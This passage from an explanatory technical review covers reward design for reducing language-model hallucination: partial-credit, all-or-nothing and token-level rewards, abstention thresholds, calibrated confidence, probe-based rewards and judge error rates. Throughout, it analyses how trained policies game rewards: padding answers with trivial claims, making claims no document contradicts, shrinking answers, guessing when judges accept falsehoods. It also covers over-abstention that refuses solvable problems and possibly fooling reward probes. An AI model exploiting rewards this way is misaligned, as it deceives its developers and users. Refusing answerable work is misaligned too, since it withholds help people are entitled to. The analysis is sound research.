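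The weighting formula doesn't measure a claim's importance to the question, although the report presents the weights as a way to concentrate the penalty on core medical errors. A trivial claim in a sentence of its own gets a high weight because it is very similar to that sentence, while a wrong dose in a sentence full of other details may get a lower one. Grouping should stop repetition, but a policy could still pad its answer with different trivial facts unless the medical criteria penalise them.

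The gate can also lower the reward when an answer improves. Suppose h, the weighted share of false or uncertain claims, is 0.2. An answer with t = 0.80 then earns about 0.785, while a better answer with t = 0.90 earns only 0.715. This can happen whenever h is above 0.08, because the gated penalty can then rise faster than the medical score.

The method worked well by the developers' own measure. On answers to HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the share of refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45% and the share of uncertain claims from 3.64% to 2.07%. The medical score fell only slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty reduced hallucinations by a similar amount but sharply lowered the medical score.

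To save time, the system checked claims less thoroughly. The small model that listed claims during training found only 72.8% of those that GPT-5 found, so many false claims may have escaped penalty. The system also stored earlier verdicts and reused them for claims with similar meanings, which cut outside searches by about 85%. The developers acknowledge that this can treat claims about different doses as the same. They rely on the grouping and weighting to limit such errors, but neither step checks the dose again.

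### All-or-nothing rewards

Padding an answer doesn't help if a single error reduces its reward to zero. Chen, Asai and colleagues gave an answer 1 point if a verifier found no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, read the whole answer at once instead of checking claims separately, which made scoring two to four times as fast as with VeriScore. They also saved time by collecting up to ten web pages for each prompt before training began.

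The table compares this reward with other ways of training Qwen3-8B. Lower is better in the first three columns. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare general answer quality, and higher is better.

| Training | Incorrect claims in long answers | Wrong answers on PopQA | Wrong answers on GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 53.0 |
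| Reward from VeriScore | 40.6% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9 |

The paper reports that the rate of incorrect claims in long answers fell by 39.3% relative to the original model. The abstract also reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, but these figures are percentage points. The relative reductions are 62% and 43%.

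Training with the all-or-nothing reward made long answers only slightly more accurate than training with the VeriScore reward, but it did much less damage to general quality. However, the VeriScore version apparently had no relevance term. Its loss of quality resembles what Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw before they added that term, so adding it might have narrowed the gap. The developers also protected general quality directly by stopping a run if any general test score fell by more than 10%.

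The reward selectively removed false claims. Biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, the trained model abstained on 55.2% of questions, and accuracy on attempted questions rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

This model should have abstained even more, according to the formula for the answering threshold. A right answer and "I don't know" both earn 1 point, and a wrong answer earns 0, so the threshold is 100%. The reward doesn't favour right answers over abstentions, so the only incentive to answer is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which usually answers. In one comparison by Chen, Asai and colleagues, the policy turned to brief, uninformative answers when the weight on this penalty was 0.001, but stayed informative at 0.003.

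The reward also doesn't penalise claims that no document mentions. If Ada Brenn's biography gave the right birth month, it could keep the prize and still earn the full point, because the obituary doesn't contradict the prize. Counting only contradictions avoids punishing true claims when the search misses the evidence, but it also allows invented claims about obscure subjects. The policy doesn't seem to have exploited this much, since the error rate still fell on the final test of long answers, which required support for each claim.

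*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter all-or-nothing rule for answers based on supplied documents. A single model writes an answer, turns its claims into questions, and then answers those questions from the documents without seeing the original answer. Hiding it is meant to keep the model from simply agreeing with what it wrote. The reward is 0 if every new answer matches the original claim and −1 if any does not.

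If the obituary were the supplied document, one question might be "In what year did Ada Brenn win a national bread prize?" The checker would reply that it can't answer, so the biography would fail. But the version Li, Zhang and colleagues tested checks only numbers, so it would miss the wrong month.

They compared this rule with a penalty equal to the share of wrong claims. The averages below cover four tests of faithfulness to documents and three tests that require combining facts from several documents. The original Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.8.

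| What they trained | Share of wrong claims | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 51.9 | 59.0 |
| Answers and checks | 55.5 | 61.3 |

The all-or-nothing rule did better in both training setups. When only the answers were trained, most of its advantage came from the faithfulness tests. When the checks were trained too, though, about 70% came from the other three tests, and the two rules scored the same on one of the faithfulness tests.

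Such comparisons may be unreliable. In another set of runs, changing the rewards from −1 for failure and 0 for success to 0 and 1 lowered the average from 59.1 to 50.4, a larger difference than the one between the two rules. Both versions reward success by 1 point more than failure, so the drop must come from how training unfolded or from chance.

The number of questions about each answer also fell during training, so each answer had fewer chances to fail. Li, Zhang and colleagues largely stopped the decline by instructing the model to ask at least three questions, although a long answer may contain many more than three numbers.

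### Rewarding individual claims

Each reward described so far is a single number for the whole answer. GRPO then rewards or penalises every token in the answer equally, so a penalty for "March" also makes "Holm" less likely. Training needs many answers to separate the words that caused the penalty from the rest.

RLFH, a method that Xueru Wen and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives rewards to tokens instead. The policy splits its own answer into statements and uses outside documents to judge whether each is true and informative. Each judgement is then turned into a reward for the tokens that make up the statement. In the baker's biography, the tokens for "March" could lose reward while those for "Holm" gained it.

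The reward that Kang and colleagues used for longer texts adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each claim. A claim therefore raises the expected reward whenever its probability of being true exceeds a fixed threshold, regardless of the rest of the answer. This makes the reward more predictable than one based on the share of supported claims, but every trivial truth earns points. Rewarding informativeness as well can reduce that problem if the judge can recognise padding.

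The three approaches compare as follows.

| Reward | Cost of checking | Effect of one wrong mark | Temptation for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of supported claims | A search and a check for each claim | Small change in the score | Add safe, trivial claims |
| All-or-nothing | As little as one check per answer | Can cost the whole reward | Write less, or make claims that no document mentions |
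| Token-level | A check for each claim, plus matching claims to words | Confined mostly to the words of that claim | Add any claim likely to earn points |

Under an all-or-nothing test, the effect of a verifier's mistakes grows quickly with answer length. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, a completely accurate answer with 50 claims has only a 36% chance of passing. Under the formula S / (T + 1), one wrong rejection lowers the same answer's score only from 0.98 to 0.96.

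The policy's own errors have the same effect. If each of 50 claims has an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole answer has an 8% chance of being correct. With eight answers per prompt, about half the groups would contain no correct answer and would give GRPO no training signal. Cutting the answer to ten claims raises the chance that it is fully correct to 60%, so the reward strongly favours shorter answers.

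An all-or-nothing reward suits short answers, which take little work to check and can realistically earn a perfect score. Partial credit gives a steadier signal for a fifty-claim report, provided that another part of the reward discourages padding. Token-level rewards should help most when an answer is largely right and has a few isolated errors, but they depend on matching each claim to the words that state it.

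## Whether the penalty can tell a guess from knowledge

All of these rewards depend on whether a claim is true, so even with a perfect verifier, a lucky guess at a village baker's birth month gets the same reward as an answer based on knowledge.

### What one lucky guess teaches

Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to the question about the baker, each naming a month, and one is right by luck. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the group's average is (1 − 7) / 8 = −0.75. The right answer is 1.75 points above the average, and each wrong answer is 0.25 points below it. Training therefore makes the right month much more likely and the other months slightly less likely. If the policy picks months at random, about half the groups of eight will contain at least one lucky guess.

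"I don't know" would have scored 0, more than the average guess, but the policy never sampled that answer, so GRPO can't reinforce it. The wrong answers don't discourage guessing either, because their seven reductions of 0.25 add up to 1.75, which cancels the gain for the lucky guess. Training on this group therefore changes which month the policy tends to name without making it less likely to name one.

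A larger penalty makes no difference here. If each wrong answer loses 9 points instead of 1, the lucky answer is 8.75 points above the average and each wrong one is 1.25 below it. Both distances are five times what they were with the 1-point penalty, and GRPO's rescaling cancels that factor, so the training signal is the same. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about a reward that deducts a fixed amount for every answer, right or wrong. If all the samples are answers, subtracting the group average cancels the deduction.

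A single abstention changes this. With one right answer, six wrong ones and one "I don't know", the average is −0.625. The abstention is 0.625 above that average, and the seven guesses' differences from it add up to −0.625, so training on this group now favours abstaining. The lucky guess still gets the largest individual boost, at 1.625.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a formula for this effect when GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For a policy that answers a question with probability h and otherwise abstains, the expected push towards answering is

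(n − 1) · h(1 − h) · (average reward for answering − reward for abstaining)

where n is the number of samples in the group. If the policy answers 99% of the time, h(1 − h) is about 0.01. If it answers half the time, the value is 0.25, so the push is about 25 times as strong. A policy that rarely abstains therefore learns slowly at first and then changes quickly. Once it almost always abstains, the push becomes weak again, and the policy has few answers left from which to learn that answering might pay.

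### How one penalty changed every answer

Bottman and Oblomkov tested abstention on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost a fixed penalty. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were right. A policy with that chance of being right on every problem would score the same on average by answering or abstaining if the penalty were 0.701 / 0.299 = 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps with penalties below and above this value, then tested it on 500 new problems. Before training, the model had abstained on 2% of these problems.

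| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering threshold | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (a quarter of break-even) | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 (0.8 times break-even) | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 (1.25 times break-even) | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 (four times break-even) | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

With the largest penalty, the policy refused even the problems the original model had solved in all eight attempts. With penalties below break-even, it still answered most problems on which its earlier success rate was below the threshold. It did not apply the threshold to each problem separately in either case. Jha and colleagues' Granite model had switched to abstaining just as abruptly.

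GRPO compares answers only with other answers to the same problem, but it updates a single set of weights, so training on one problem also changes how the policy handles others. Suppose the policy has a 95% chance of success on half the problems and a 45% chance on the other half, for an average of 70%. With a penalty of 9.38, answering an easy problem scores 0.48 points on average and answering a hard one scores -4.71. If every update changes the tendency to abstain equally on all problems, the losses on hard problems outweigh the gains on easy ones, and the policy learns to abstain on both.

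Bottman and Oblomkov measured this kind of spillover on a logic task with two types of puzzle. Before training, updating the model on one type changed its verdicts on the other about as much as updating it on that other type did. They did not measure spillover for abstention, so it is a likely but unproven explanation of the maths result.

With a penalty of 2.93, the policy kept answering because it got better at maths. Its accuracy on the problems it answered rose above the 75% threshold within 40 steps, and from then on answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining. The policy also became somewhat selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems that the original model had solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1% of the rest. With the largest penalty, accuracy also rose, to 80% in one run and 77% in the other, but the threshold was 90%, and the policy stopped answering before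 it could improve further.

Practice probably helps less with recalled facts. Solving one maths problem can teach a method that works on the next, but learning one baker's birthday reveals nothing about another's. A policy that abstains too much on factual questions may therefore be less likely to recover. The experiment leaves this open, since it covered one small model on one kind of maths, with one or two runs per penalty.

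Starting with a lenient reward and making it stricter later may prevent such a collapse. On the harder version of their logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded only verified answers, then switched to a reward that included a guaranteed amount for a false but uncheckable verdict. The three models trained this way gave the honest verdict 78–82% of the time at the end of training, against 20–47% for models trained on the second reward from the start. The equivalent for abstention, which they didn't test, would be to start with a small penalty and increase it as accuracy improves. This would keep the policy answering for longer but still apply the same penalty to every question.

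### Estimating knowledge from repeated answers

Another approach is to estimate what the policy knows about each question and reward it accordingly. Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, did this with reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF). They had GPT-3.5 write questions and answers from Wikipedia articles, then had the policy answer each question several times. Their tool, DreamCatcher, scored the policy's answers by how well they agreed with each other and with GPT-3.5's answer. It also used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the policy's internal activity, to predict whether the policy knew the answer.

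DreamCatcher sorted the questions into three groups and ranked possible replies differently in each:

- If the policy's answers were consistently right, a right answer ranked above an admission of doubt.
- If they were consistently wrong, an admission of doubt ranked above an invented answer.
- If they were mixed, a right answer ranked first, an admission of doubt second and an invented answer last.

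Liang and colleagues trained a reward model on these rankings, then used it to train the policy with PPO. The reward model started from the same language model as the policy, so it shares the policy's gaps in knowledge. That is a drawback when the reward model has to check facts, but it may help here, because the reward model has to recognise what the policy doesn't know. To make sure that the policy tried the preferred replies, the researchers included the first few words of one, such as an admission of doubt, in some training prompts for the policy to continue.

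The labels were rough because DreamCatcher counted an answer as correct if its total score was above the median, so about half of all answers counted as correct however much the model knew. Across five models from three families, the share of known questions was always between 45% and 52%. The probe was more than 85% accurate in most setups, but Liang and colleagues had trained and tested it only on clear cases, leaving out the questions in between. A single lucky guess could also move an unknown question into the mixed group, where the lucky answer would rank above an admission of doubt.

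After RLKF, TruthfulQA scores rose for four of the five models and fell slightly for the fifth. The largest gain was from 43.7% to 49.1%. But TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common myths. RLKF was meant to make models abstain more on questions they couldn't answer than on ones they could, and Liang and colleagues did not report whether it did.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, estimate knowledge during training instead, from the answers that GRPO already samples. Their method starts with TruthRL's rewards of +1, 0 and −1. For each question, it calculates the share p of attempted answers that were right. After GRPO has scaled the rewards, the method adds

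1 − 2p

to the score of every abstention. Suppose a group has one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. Then p is 1/6, and each abstention's score rises from 0.71 to 1.37. If five answers had been right and one wrong, p would be 5/6 and each abstention's score would fall from −0.71 to −1.37.

The adjustment comes after scaling because a higher reward for abstaining would also raise the group average, which would reduce the credit given to rare right answers. When Pan and colleagues put the adjustment in the reward instead, average accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with TruthRL's fixed reward, and the abstention score was only 0.15 points higher.

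TIAR only strengthens TruthRL's existing incentives. Its adjustment changes sign when half the attempts are right, which is already TruthRL's threshold, so the point at which abstaining becomes worthwhile stays the same. The adjustment does nothing when a group contains no abstentions, and a lucky guess still receives the full reward for a right answer. Eight samples also give a noisy estimate, since a policy with a 30% chance of being right will get at least half of eight answers right about one time in five.

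Pan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models and tested them on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions, many of which a model should decline to answer. They measured abstention with an F1 score, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions the model declined. TIAR beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets in a single training run. In the abstract, they claim the best score in five of six categories, but they name only three when discussing the results, one for Llama and two for Qwen. Accuracy and abstention both collapsed when the strength of the adjustment was 0.3 instead of 1, so training may be unstable.

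AbstentionBench tests a different skill from recognising unlearned facts. Its questions include false premises, missing context and matters of opinion, which a model can learn to spot from the wording. But the wording of a question about a baker's birthday doesn't show whether the model has learned the date.

Both methods assume that guesses vary. If the policy always answers "March" when it hasn't learned someone's birth month, it will be right every time about a baker born in March, and repeated sampling will wrongly classify the guess as knowledge.

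### Paying for accurate confidence

A policy can also give an answer along with the chance that it is right. RLCR, from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), rewards both parts. As Bottman and Oblomkov describe it, the method adds a Brier score for stated confidence to the reward for a correct answer. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The policy therefore earns

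1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

The table applies this to a random guess at the baker's birth month.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average for a 1 in 12 guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.66 |

When the guess happens to be right, high confidence still earns the most. But over many guesses, 8% earns the most because it is close to the true chance. In general, if the chance of being right is p, the expected Brier score is

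(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The policy controls only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p. Leng and colleagues' linear adjustment, by contrast, always favoured either the highest or the lowest confidence. Damani and colleagues reported that RLCR improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score, which also favours honest confidence but punishes confident mistakes more heavily. A policy that states confidence q receives log q if its answer is right and log(1 − q) if it is wrong. A wrong answer receives −2.3 at 90% confidence and −4.6 at 99%, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. A reward based on confidence alone would give a perfect score to a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. RLCR prevents this by adding a point for a correct answer.

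RLCR's reward doesn't encourage abstention. If the policy honestly states its chance p of being right, its average reward is p², which is never below 0. If "I don't know" earned 0, the policy would never do worse on average by guessing and stating a low confidence. An answer such as "March, 8% sure" is not a fabricated claim, but a reader has to notice the number. A developer could hide answers below a chosen confidence, and could set different thresholds for different users without retraining.

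Calibrated confidence also helps identify guesses only if it differs between questions. Suppose a policy has a 95% chance of being right on the half of the questions it knows and a 5% chance on the half it guesses. If it states 50% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are guesses. Its average Brier score is 0.25. Stating 95% on the questions it knows and 5% on the rest would improve the score to about 0.05. The reward therefore favours giving the two kinds of question different confidence levels, if the policy can tell them apart.

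### Rewards from the model's internal activity

A probe might detect a difference between guessing and knowing that the policy's words don't show. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built rewards from probes on Gemma-3-12B-IT. Gemma wrote long answers on subjects such as law and biology. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, then listed the factual claims and marked each as supported or invented. The researchers trained one probe to locate claims from Gemma's internal activity and another to predict whether each claim was invented.

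When the second probe flags a claim, the policy keeps, retracts or corrects it in a separate exchange. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's verdicts, score the retractions and corrections, and these scores become the reward. Because training changes the policy, a probe reading its activity might reward a change in that activity rather than a better correction. Prasad and colleagues therefore had the reward probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the policy's text.

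In principle, such a probe could treat a lucky guess like any other guess. Gemini's labels record only whether a claim is true, so a lucky "March" counts as supported. But if Gemma has no information about the baker, its internal activity shouldn't distinguish a lucky "March" from an unlucky "October". The probe would then learn to give both the same score, the average chance that such claims are true. Prasad and colleagues did not test the probe on lucky guesses.

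The full system reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original Gemma. Of those 58 percentage points, 13 came directly from fixing or retracting flagged claims, and 35 came from inserting the corrections while Gemma was still generating the answer, which made the rest of it more accurate. Only 10 came from the trained policy fabricating less on its own. The system also used extra computation to sample 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and choose among them with the probes.

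Gemma without reinforcement learning also hallucinated much less when the probes flagged claims and it inserted its own corrections. The reduction was comparable to the 31% that the trained policy achieved when its corrections stayed outside the answer. Much of the benefit therefore comes from monitoring the model while it writes. Developers who trained the policy and then removed the probes would keep only the 10% reduction.

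That 10% doesn't seem to come from shorter or vaguer answers. The policy made 63.4 claims per answer after training and 63.6 before, and Gemini preferred the trained policy's answers in 50.9% of comparisons. Prasad and colleagues estimated that using Gemini with web search for the reward would have cost about $344,000 over the first 300 training steps, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

In the full system, the probes caught only 56% of hallucinations, and the policy handled 42% of those badly. Gemini provided both the training labels and the final verdicts through the same process, although Prasad and colleagues also checked samples by hand. They saw no sign that the policy had learned to fool the reward probes after 360 steps, but they acknowledge that further training could change this.

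### Choosing which answers to show

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and train a second component to decide which answers to show. Terven and colleagues compared this approach with reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-14B and short factual questions from the TriviaQA and NQ-Open datasets.

To train the selector, they had the original model write four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and marked each answer against reference answers. The selector, a lightly modified copy of the same model, learned to predict from the question and answer whether the answer was right. They calibrated its predictions on another 500 questions. When someone asks a question, the original model writes an answer and the selector estimates the chance that it is right. The system shows the answer if that chance is above the requested threshold and otherwise replies "IDK".

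They also trained four versions of the policy with reinforcement learning, varying how many answers they compared at once, whether each question came with one or several thresholds, and whether the reward matched the threshold in the prompt. They tested all the methods at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which they had not used in training. At threshold t, a right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t and an abstention earned 0. The table shows averages across both thresholds, with three runs of each trained method.

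| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong among answered | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong among answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Original model's calibrated confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
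| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector showed more answers than when answers were chosen by the model's own calibrated confidence, and a smaller share of them were wrong. The selector also improved in all three runs. Reinforcement learning made the policy much more cautious than prompting alone did, but the differences between versions of reinforcement learning changed direction from run to run. Even a reward that matched the requested threshold was not reliably better than a fixed one.

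This comparison doesn't prove that selectors are better in general, because each reinforcement-learning run used only 504 questions, while the selector trained on all 2,000. But the selector's three runs took less than two hours in total, while the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took almost 24.

On NQ-Open, the selector was overconfident. At the 85% threshold, 33.8% of the answers it showed were marked wrong, though the threshold allows at most 15%. Some of those answers were in fact correct. Terven and colleagues checked 150 responses from both datasets and found 40 correct ones that the automatic comparison had rejected. Correcting those marks raised the selector's NQ-Open score to about −0.004, still no better than always abstaining. A selector that learns which trivia answers to trust may need new calibration data for each kind of question.

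The selector also doesn't change the policy, which still invents answers. The system hides an answer if the selector gives it a low enough probability of being correct. This works for a one-line reply, but removing one doubtful claim from a long biography requires finding the claim and rewriting the text around it.

### Whether models can use what they know

All these methods depend on the model having some internal signal of whether it knows a fact, as Schulman suggested. Probes can often detect such a signal, but it may not affect the model's behaviour. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether it does.

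Researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and gave them to GPT-4o. They measured its confidence by the probability it gave its chosen option, calibrated on other questions. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should abstain mostly on the questions where its earlier confidence was low.

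Confidence did predict abstention, about ten times as strongly as the difficulty of the question, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant information. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence before offering the option to abstain, so that option couldn't have influenced the measurement.

But GPT-4o didn't use its confidence very efficiently. Without the fifth option, it got 63.7% of the questions right and 36.3% wrong. With it, the model got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on the rest. It lost about 34 right answers per hundred questions to avoid 23 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is penalised about 1.5 times as heavily as a right one is rewarded. Its measured confidence was better than this suggests, since on the calibration questions a right answer had higher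 confidence than a wrong one about 90% of the time. Training could therefore improve how the model uses its confidence, even without making that confidence more reliable.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. As Fein and colleagues did for hedging, they found a direction for confidence by comparing 25 questions where Gemma was confident with 25 where it was not. Adding this direction while Gemma read new questions made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more. Abstention ranged from 66.5% with the strongest subtraction to 7.0% with the strongest addition.

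This shows that the direction affects abstention, but it doesn't measure only knowledge. Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in the abstain option, so the direction partly represents the choice to abstain. Accuracy also rose only slightly, from 53.7% when Gemma answered almost all of the questions to 59.2% when it answered a third of them. Turning its confidence down made it refuse many questions it would have answered correctly.

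The study used multiple-choice questions, where the model can compare the options. Recalling a baker's birthday without any options may produce a weaker signal. Gemma's behaviour also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Kumaran and colleagues first gave it a prompt written for GPT-4o, which told it to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold. It abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 rewordings with a threshold of 100%, and 13 of them made it abstain on more than 80% of the questions.

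## Measuring how reliable the judge is

Training rewards a policy according to the judge's verdict, even when the verdict is wrong. Accepting false answers rewards the policy for fabricating, while rejecting true ones discourages it from stating correct facts. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often the judge makes each mistake, so it isn't enough to predict how training will change the policy.

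### How each mistake moves the answering threshold

Let α be the share of false answers that the judge accepts and β the share of true answers that it rejects. If the policy has a chance p of being right, the judge accepts its answer with probability

p · (1 − β) + (1 − p) · α

Suppose an accepted answer earns 1 point, a rejected one loses w points and an abstention earns 0. Answering pays when the chance of acceptance is above t = w / (1 + w), which is the answering threshold under a perfect judge. Solving for p gives the threshold under the real judge:

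(t − α) / (1 − α − β)

With a penalty of 1 point, the threshold t is 0.5. If the judge accepts 30% of false answers and rejects 10% of true ones, the threshold falls to 0.2 / 0.6, or 0.33. If it accepts half of all false answers, a wrong answer gains a point as often as it loses one, so the expected penalty is zero and the policy never does worse on average by guessing.

| False answers accepted | True answers rejected | Threshold, penalty 1 | Threshold, penalty 3 | Threshold, penalty 9 |
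|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 81% | 100% |
| 30% | 10% | 33% | 75% | 100% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 63% | 100% |
| 10% | 30% | 67% | Never answer | Never answer |

A larger penalty protects against false answers that the judge accepts, but the policy also loses much more when the judge rejects a true answer. If the judge rejects 10% of true answers and the penalty is 9, a policy that is certain of its answer averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points, the same as if it refused every question. The penalty should therefore depend on the judge's error rates. If both error rates are 10%, a penalty of about 4.6 sets the confidence threshold for answering at 90%, whereas a perfect judge would require a penalty of 9.

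*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. This is plausible when the policy always answers. A judge with rates of 30% and 10% still accepts true answers three times as often as false ones, so training still favours true answers, though with a weaker signal. But when the policy can abstain, the same errors also change the confidence threshold above which training favours answering over abstaining.

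The formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on every question, but judges without a reference do worst on questions they can't answer themselves. If they mostly err by accepting false answers on those questions, the threshold falls furthest where the policy is most likely to invent something.

Real judges with the same overall score can differ this much. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared a general language model, gpt-6-sol, with five decision models, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and give a probability for each instead of writing text. One test used 2,675 responses that language models had written from supplied documents and in which people had marked unsupported content. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty responses the judge flagged and the share of sound ones it passed.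 The last column applies the formula above with a penalty of 1.

| Judge | Faulty responses accepted | Sound responses rejected | Balanced accuracy | Answering threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx (decision model) | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | 28% |
| jev (decision model) | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | 45% |
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | 68% |

The three would tie on a leaderboard. But if used as a training reward, pplx would encourage the policy to guess, and gpt-6-sol would encourage it to hold back answers that are probably right.

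### Labelling the policy's own answers

To measure the two error rates, a developer needs answers that people have checked. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Sample answers from the current policy to the kinds of prompt used in training.
2. Have at least two people check each answer against evidence, without seeing the judge's verdict, and then settle their disagreements.
3. Run the judge with the same prompt, documents and settings as in training.
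4. Calculate the shares of accepted falsehoods and rejected truths separately, for familiar and unfamiliar questions.
5. Repeat the test on fresh answers as the policy changes, and whenever anyone changes the judge.

The answers used to test the judge should come from the policy, because other texts contain different mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested six judges on two datasets that contain both contradicted facts and invented ones. In one, GPT-4o had planted the errors, and all six judges scored 12 to 18 points higher on the inventions than on the contradictions. In the other, chatbots had made the errors on their own, and the gap was inconsistent. A judge's success at finding planted inventions may be a poor guide to how well it finds the ones a policy produces.

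The sample also has to be large. Suppose people find 200 false answers and the judge accepts 60 of them. The measured rate is 30%, but because of sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 36%. If the judge also rejects 10% of true answers, the answering threshold could be anywhere from 26% to 39%. A policy that is wrong one time in ten would have to write 2,000 answers to produce 200 false ones.

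Many papers summarise a judge's agreement with people as Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If 90 of 100 answers are true, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the labels 90% of the time, but chance agreement is also 90%, so its kappa is 0. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 84.4% of the criteria for a set of medical answers, for a kappa of 0.67. If each had marked 90% of the criteria as met, chance agreement would have been 82%, and the same 84.4% agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.13.

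Kappa doesn't replace the two error rates, though. If half the answers are false, a judge that accepts 30% of falsehoods and rejects 10% of truths has a kappa of 0.6, and so does a judge with those rates swapped. With a penalty of 1, the answering threshold is 33% under the first judge and 67% under the second.

A judge's kappa with people should also be compared with the kappa between people. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) audited eight judges on four datasets. On PandaLM, a set of comparisons between answers to general instructions, the best judge had a kappa of 0.75 with people, compared with 0.92 between people, so it had clear room to improve. On a set of technical questions, the best judge's kappa of 0.62 was already higher than the 0.56 between people, so better labels would be needed to show any further progress.

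### When the label is wrong

Human labels can be mistaken, and each mistaken label makes a correct verdict look like an error. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) rechecked human labels of unsupported content in two sets of news summaries. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash read each article and summary, gave a verdict with a reason, and quoted any unsupported text. Two people then reviewed cases where the models and the original label did not all agree.

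In some of these cases, both models disagreed with the label. The reviewers judged the models correct in 15 of 21 such cases (71%) in one dataset and 55 of 63 (87%) in the other. Across both datasets, they agreed with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where both had flagged a summary labelled faithful, but in only 27 of the 40 where both had cleared a summary labelled faulty. Careful readers had apparently missed some unsupported details that a model could identify.

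The reviewers were two of the study's authors, and they saw the original labels and the models' reasons before deciding. A persuasive reason may have swayed some of their decisions. They also did not recheck cases where the models and the label agreed, so any error all three shared stayed in the data. A fairer recheck would hide the models' verdicts and include a random sample of the cases where all three agreed.

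### What the public tests measure

Developers who can't afford their own labels often rely on public benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which Fein and colleagues used to test their corrections, has a factual accuracy section built from 475 questions that people had asked chatbots. Each question comes with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, and the judge has to score the accurate one highest. Picking at random would succeed 25% of the time. Some of the inaccurate answers arose naturally, and others came from models told to make subtle factual errors.

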